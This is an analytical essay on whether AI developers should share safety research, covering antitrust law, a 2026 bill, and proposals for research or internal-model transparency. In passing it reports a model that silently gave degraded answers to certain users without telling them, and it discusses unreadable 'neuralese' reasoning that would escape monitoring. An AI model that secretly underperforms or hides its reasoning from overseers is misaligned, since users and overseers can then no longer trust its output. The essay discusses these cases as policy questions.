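Car companies have an extra reason to keep safety findings secret, because they must demonstrate safety before they can put their cars on the road, and whoever solves a safety problem first can sell first. AI developers have mostly been free to release models without passing such a test. If governments introduce one, developers will have a stronger reason both to do safety research and to hide it, unless the law requires them to share their findings.

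Secrecy may have one benefit, because a company that can't use its rivals' safety research has to hire its own safety team. That team then understands the methods better, and the company has less money to spend on making models more capable. But a company that doesn't hire a safety team will release a model that its rivals' research could have made safer.

### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead examines whether cooperation on AI safety could raise concerns about limiting output, fixing prices, dividing markets or exchanging commercially sensitive information. An accident report should pose little antitrust risk if it leaves out prices and product plans. An agreement to pause is riskier, since customers would have to wait longer for new models whatever the companies' motive. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of legal action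 can deter cooperation, and recommends new legislation or official guidance based on existing rules for information sharing and joint research.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with other AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026).

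Lehane and Amodei may have had different activities in mind. Lehane was describing cooperation on safety, while Amodei also wanted competitors to coordinate to slow development. Several antitrust experts thought existing law would allow companies to coordinate against a catastrophe, and cited an earlier government statement that firms may share information about cybersecurity. That statement is a much better precedent for reporting an attack than for agreeing to stop training.

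A bill by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies exchange information and assistance on certain risks, including distillation by adversary states, help with making weapons, and loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first sent the Justice Department written notice explaining the risk. Price-fixing, boycotts and market-sharing would remain illegal.

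A company that claimed the bill's protection in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with such a risk. The bill allows no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve any other purpose. Companies might find this hard to prove for actions against distillation, because stopping it also protects their revenue. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) nevertheless presents distillation as the main reason for the bill, and lists Google among its supporters.

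A company that received information would also have to use it for security and set up controls to limit other uses. It could easily limit other uses of a list of suspicious accounts. But if Google explained how it detects hidden shortcuts, Birch's engineers would still know the method when they went back to improving their next product. The bill therefore depends on separating safety knowledge from capability knowledge, which is difficult in practice.

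The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret. A rival outside an agreement to delay might therefore not know about the delay, so it could not slow down in response. Secrecy does protect the details of the risk, and the companies that agreed to the delay could still announce it themselves.

It is uncertain whether the bill will become law. Schiff and Banks also submitted it as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to GovInfo, the government's document service. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that Congress was still preparing the final package for release in early December. The administration typically lobbies for final changes at this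 stage. The year before, Nvidia and the White House got another of Banks's measures removed.

The administration has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time. He thinks the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption would let existing ones cooperate. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

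This criticism is stronger against common standards than against sharing findings. If SAFA requires an expensive audit, the cost will burden a small developer more than Google, and the largest companies will have helped decide who needs one. Published warnings are free to read, so Cohere can use Google's account of its training mistake as easily as OpenAI can, but only members benefit from a private exchange in the Frontier Model Forum. The large companies could answer part of the criticism by publishing every warning that would not help an attacker and sharing the rest privately.

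## Proposals to open frontier research or internal models to rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange some safety findings but keep their training methods and unreleased models to themselves. Two proposals from 2026 would end part of that secrecy. Under *total research transparency*, developers would publish nearly all their research. Under *internal model transparency*, they could keep their research secret but would have to share the models their own staff use. Supporters of both hope to slow the race by making a lead less valuable.

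*AI 2040*, a July 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China regulate advanced AI together, with total research transparency as part of the plan. It does not predict that this will happen. In its scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

### What may leave the data center

The AI Futures Project compared four sets of rules for the data centers where companies develop new models.

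| Option | What leaves | What stays inside | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Code, algorithms, experiments and the AI's written reasoning, for anyone to read | Weights, much of the training data and some settings | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, and the researchers, who go home at times | Code, experiments and whatever the governments remove from the reports | About 47% |
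| Algorithmic security | Nothing except finished weights | Everything else, including the researchers | About 14% |
| Ban on compute-intensive research | Nothing new, because large-scale research stops | Existing models' weights | No estimate |

Wherever the rules allow new models, finished weights may also travel to guarded data centers that run them for customers.

Under total research transparency, companies would still own their machines, but anyone could buy computing time at the same sites and run experiments on a partly trained model. Nobody could look at the weights, not even the researchers who trained them. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that customers' conversations are a separate matter and should stay private.

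Thieves might try to smuggle weights out among the published research, so the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. An auction would decide who could use the connection, and a public archive would keep a copy of everything sent. At one megabyte a second, a file the size of R1's weights (671 billion parameters, at one byte each) would take almost eight days to send, even if the thief won every auction. The text of a research paper would take less than a second, so the limit protects large files such as weights much better than it protects written training methods.

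Filtered transparency would put researchers and auditors from both countries inside a security boundary, but researchers who went home would take their ideas with them. Algorithmic security would forbid them to leave or send messages, so outsiders would have to trust the auditors almost completely. According to the research organization RAND, ideas are harder to contain than weights because a company can keep weights in one guarded place, while insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

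The percentages in the table refer to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same performance from less computing power. The authors, who say they are not security experts, call the figures very rough guesses. The figures depend mainly on what kind of progress developers make. A researcher can remember a new architecture or describe it in a few pages, so it will probably leak. A huge dataset is much harder to carry away, and much of the training data would stay inside the company even under total transparency.

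Nobody knows the balance between the two. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data explains most of the progress that people credit to algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2. If this is right, much less than 67% may leak. But companies would also have more left to hide from each other, which weakens the argument that transparency would stop them from racing.

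### Why publish everything

The AI Futures Project recommends total transparency mainly because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Governments would have to decide which methods are too dangerous, and the only experts with up-to-date information now work for the companies that would be regulated.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee describes how disclosure works now. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, and could not simply ask companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. When more people joined the discussion, they raised many new considerations.

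According to the plan, transparency is also likely to weaken the race, because better algorithms are AI companies' main advantage over competitors and a company would lose that advantage if it had to publish its algorithms.

Their example is "neuralese", reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Today's models reason largely in ordinary language, which developers can monitor. A model that instead passed strings of numbers from one step to the next might be more capable. Many researchers think it would be a shame to lose readable reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a rival does. Under total transparency, each company could see that no rival was making a serious attempt, and would know that rivals would immediately learn of anything it discovered. If the research were visible only to government auditors, companies would again be tempted to explore neuralese,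 and one that had made progress would also have a reason to persuade the auditors that neuralese was harmless.

Whether a requirement to publish deters research depends on how quickly rivals can use what they read. Suppose that research on neuralese would cost one developer, Alder, 4 units, and that each month of having the method alone is worth 1. If Alder can keep the method secret for a year, it gains 8. If it has to publish and its rival, Birch, needs two months to catch up, Alder would lose 2, so it doesn't start the research. If Birch needs six months, Alder still gains 2.

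### What developers would still compete for

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that an inventor can have this kind of head start even when it shares an idea freely. It can also profit by owning something that the idea makes more valuable. For example, a mining company gains from a technique that opens up its own ore deposits, even if other companies copy it.

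*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms made models about 22,000 times as efficient over ten years. In a summary of the paper, MIT FutureTech reports that most of the innovations its researchers tested help small and large models equally, but that these account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the decade's improvement came from innovations that help more as training runs grow. A developer with ten times as many chips as its rival may therefore gain more from the same published method.

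Products would also matter more. According to Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, profits in a crowded market will go mostly to companies that build the best products on top of AI models or own the computing power to run them. Researchers would still compete for prestige, and they would have even more reason to be first if everyone could see who had made each discovery.

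The AI Futures Project wants most future improvement to come from larger training runs, because governments can count chips much more easily than ideas. It does not try to end competition over computing power. Transparency would shift part of the race to that competition, which regulators can watch. This seems a gain, though a smaller one than removing the reason to race.

The rule might also slow research because companies would invest less if they could not keep the profits. Economists usually worry about this effect, but here it is the aim. However, Bostrom points out that openness also spares companies from repeating each other's work. He could not say in general whether requiring more openness would speed up or slow down progress.

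### What covert projects would gain

Anyone who secretly broke the agreement could use the published research. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence, if it began a year before the deal.

Suppose legal developers' methods become 100 times as efficient during the agreement, and the leak percentages apply to orders of magnitude. A covert project's methods would become about 22 times as efficient under total transparency, nine times under filtered transparency and twice under algorithmic security. A covert project with 1% of the world's chips would then control about 0.2% of the world's effective computing power under total transparency and about 0.02% under algorithmic security.

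The proposal accepts this drawback because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. It would let legal computing power grow quickly but hold back algorithmic progress, so that there is little to leak. MIT FutureTech's results support this approach, since a project with few chips would benefit less from methods that work best at large scale. But those results describe innovations of the past decade. Some critics fear that researchers will publish a new kind of algorithm that needs only modest hardware, and that rules for giant data centers would not contain it.

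*Additional research for Plan A* also mentions an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly use them for prohibited research if the agreement collapsed. The paper suggests exploring a version of the plan that limits computing power instead of algorithms.

### Sharing the model instead

Internal model transparency, proposed in September 2026, would require much less. Once a developer used a model internally, the developer would have to serve it to researchers at rival developers. The proposal is aimed at the use of AI to build better AI.

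In the proposal's hypothetical example, Google DeepMind specializes in science and Anthropic in coding. DeepMind's Gemini earns an A in science and a B− in coding, while Anthropic's Claude earns an A− in coding. Anthropic can use Claude to help build a new version that earns an A+ in science, which turns its lead in coding into a lead everywhere.

If DeepMind could use the same Claude, Anthropic would lose this advantage. DeepMind could even gain an advantage over Anthropic, because it could combine Claude with scientific data that Anthropic does not have, without sharing that data. The author expects every developer to respond by spending less on coding models and more on things it can keep to itself. AI research would then slow down without an official speed limit.

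Whether the rule would slow development depends on how else a developer can profit from a coding model. Suppose a better model costs 6 to build. If only Alder has it, faster research and a lead over Birch are worth 10 to Alder. If both have it, the faster research is worth 3 to each. Today Alder gains 4 by building the model. Under the rule both would have it, so Alder would lose 3 by building it while Birch would gain 3 without building anything, and each would wait for the other. But if Alder can also earn 5 by selling the model to customers, it gains 2 and builds it anyway. The author acknowledges that this is a problem, because coding models already bring developers a lot of revenue.

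The proposal's most important caveat is that the rule would probably speed up AI progress at first. Developers that had fallen behind could use the leader's best model to get back into the race, and a slowdown is harder to arrange among many developers than among a few. If the law applied only in the United States, American developers would also lose some of their lead over Chinese ones.

The rule could improve safety testing. OpenAI and Anthropic's planned agreement covers only commercial models, but some serious failures involve models that no customer can use. For example, a "research-only" OpenAI model was behind a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face. If Anthropic's and DeepMind's safety teams had been able to use that model, they might have found the danger before the incident.

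In June, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, suggested a stricter rule (Fortune, 2026). The developer with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. This does not follow, because a rival could use the model to build a better one, advancing the frontier and taking the lead.

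### Serving rivals a weaker model

A developer forced to help its rivals might give them a worse version of its model. Anthropic showed in June 2026 that this is technically possible, although no law required it to serve anyone. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document disclosed hidden limits on its help with cutting-edge AI development. When Fable 5 detected such a request, it gave a less effective answer without notifying the user.

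Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests from AI researchers, including some who usually side with the company, Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) suggests that the safeguards were silent because people trying to evade them could learn from visible refusals which attempts had failed. But users could not tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Several safety researchers hesitated to use Fable 5 because they did not know whether the limits applied to their work.

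A rival with access only to the weaker version would have nothing to compare it with, so an inspector would have to test both. If the full model completed 70% of a set of research tasks and the weaker one 60%, the inspector would have to give each version about 350 tasks to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual statistical standard. That is easy for short programming problems but hard for projects that take days. The inspector would also have to send the tasks through rivals' ordinary accounts, because otherwise the developer could recognize the test and provide the full model.

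The developer could also charge too much, limit how often rivals used the model, or refuse to let them train it for their own tasks. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay about outside safety researchers, lists these obstacles along with delay. It uses the AI Futures Project's forecasts to estimate how much each model would speed up software research:

| Date | Newest internal model | Model from three months earlier |
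|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times |

The forecasts are highly speculative, but they show why a delay that hardly matters now could later preserve most of a leader's advantage. According to the essay, they probably overstate the gap for outside safety researchers, who do other kinds of work. That caveat applies less to a rival developer, which does the same kind of work as the leader.

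### A recipe or the use of an artifact

Total research transparency would mainly share recipes. It would also put failed experiments, and the evidence behind successful ones, on the public record. Internal model transparency would let rivals use a model that stays on its owner's computers.

| | Total research transparency | Internal model transparency |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival can do | Build its own version and adapt the method | Do its research with the leader's model |
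| What the leader keeps | Weights and much of its data | Weights, data and methods |
| Can the leader take it back? | No | Yes, by cutting off access |
| Who has to agree | The United States and China | At first, perhaps only the United States |
| What inspectors check | Everything that research computers do | Whether rivals get the model that staff use |

A rival with access to the leader's model (the second column) could distill it or use it to help rediscover the leader's methods. If the law allowed the leader to block requests made for these purposes, it would also give the leader an excuse to weaken the service.

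Both proposals would shorten the time that internal capabilities stay hidden, which would make an agreement to pace development easier to sustain. Developers would also learn that they were close to each other, which is dangerous in several race models.

### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom worried that openness would lead to a close race. If everyone has the same algorithms, he argued, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the frontier. He thought this would leave the leader less room for caution.

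A developer with only a small lead might be unable to pause. Suppose making a new AI safe takes six months after it is otherwise finished. A leader that is a year ahead can do the work and stay in front, but one that is a month ahead would lose its lead to a less careful rival. A small lead might also prevent the developer from accepting a safety measure that made its AI less useful. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it without falling behind.

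More competitors make both problems worse. If each developer near the frontier has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three developers and 88% with 20.

Bostrom still thought that sharing safety methods and goals was probably good, and that open research made it less likely that a small group would capture all the benefits of AI. The leader may also keep more of its lead than he feared if it has more computing power than its rivals, since much algorithmic progress depends on scale.

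Under the AI Futures Project's plan, a developer would not need a lead to pause without falling behind, because an agreement would require its rivals to pause too and everyone could see whether they had. The project also wants other companies to catch up, so that no company or country can use AI to dominate the rest. Some supporters of openness add that a leader might not use a larger lead to work on safety.

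Internal model transparency has no such agreement, so Bostrom's objection applies to it more strongly. If Alder is three months ahead, it can delay a training run by six weeks, as Anthropic did in November, and stay ahead. If Birch's access to Alder's models cuts the lead to one month, the same delay puts Alder behind. The author hopes developers will have less reason to hurry in the first place. The rule does give Alder one new reason for caution, because it can withhold a risky model from Birch as long as its own staff do not use it either.

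How well total transparency works depends on the agreement behind it. In the plan's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release, and developers everywhere see the results. Chinese regulators consider the research safe and American regulators do not, so the two presidents argue, threaten each other and finally agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure for settling disputes, and that neither country would accept such a deal when each could cripple the other's computing industry. One of the plan's authors replied that even without fixed procedures, transparency and the threat of retaliation would be a significant improvement on the present, and invited better ideas.

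A better procedure would still leave a timing problem. In the example, the company's results become public before anyone decides to ban the research. The ban can stop legal developers from continuing, but people running a covert project will already have read how to begin.
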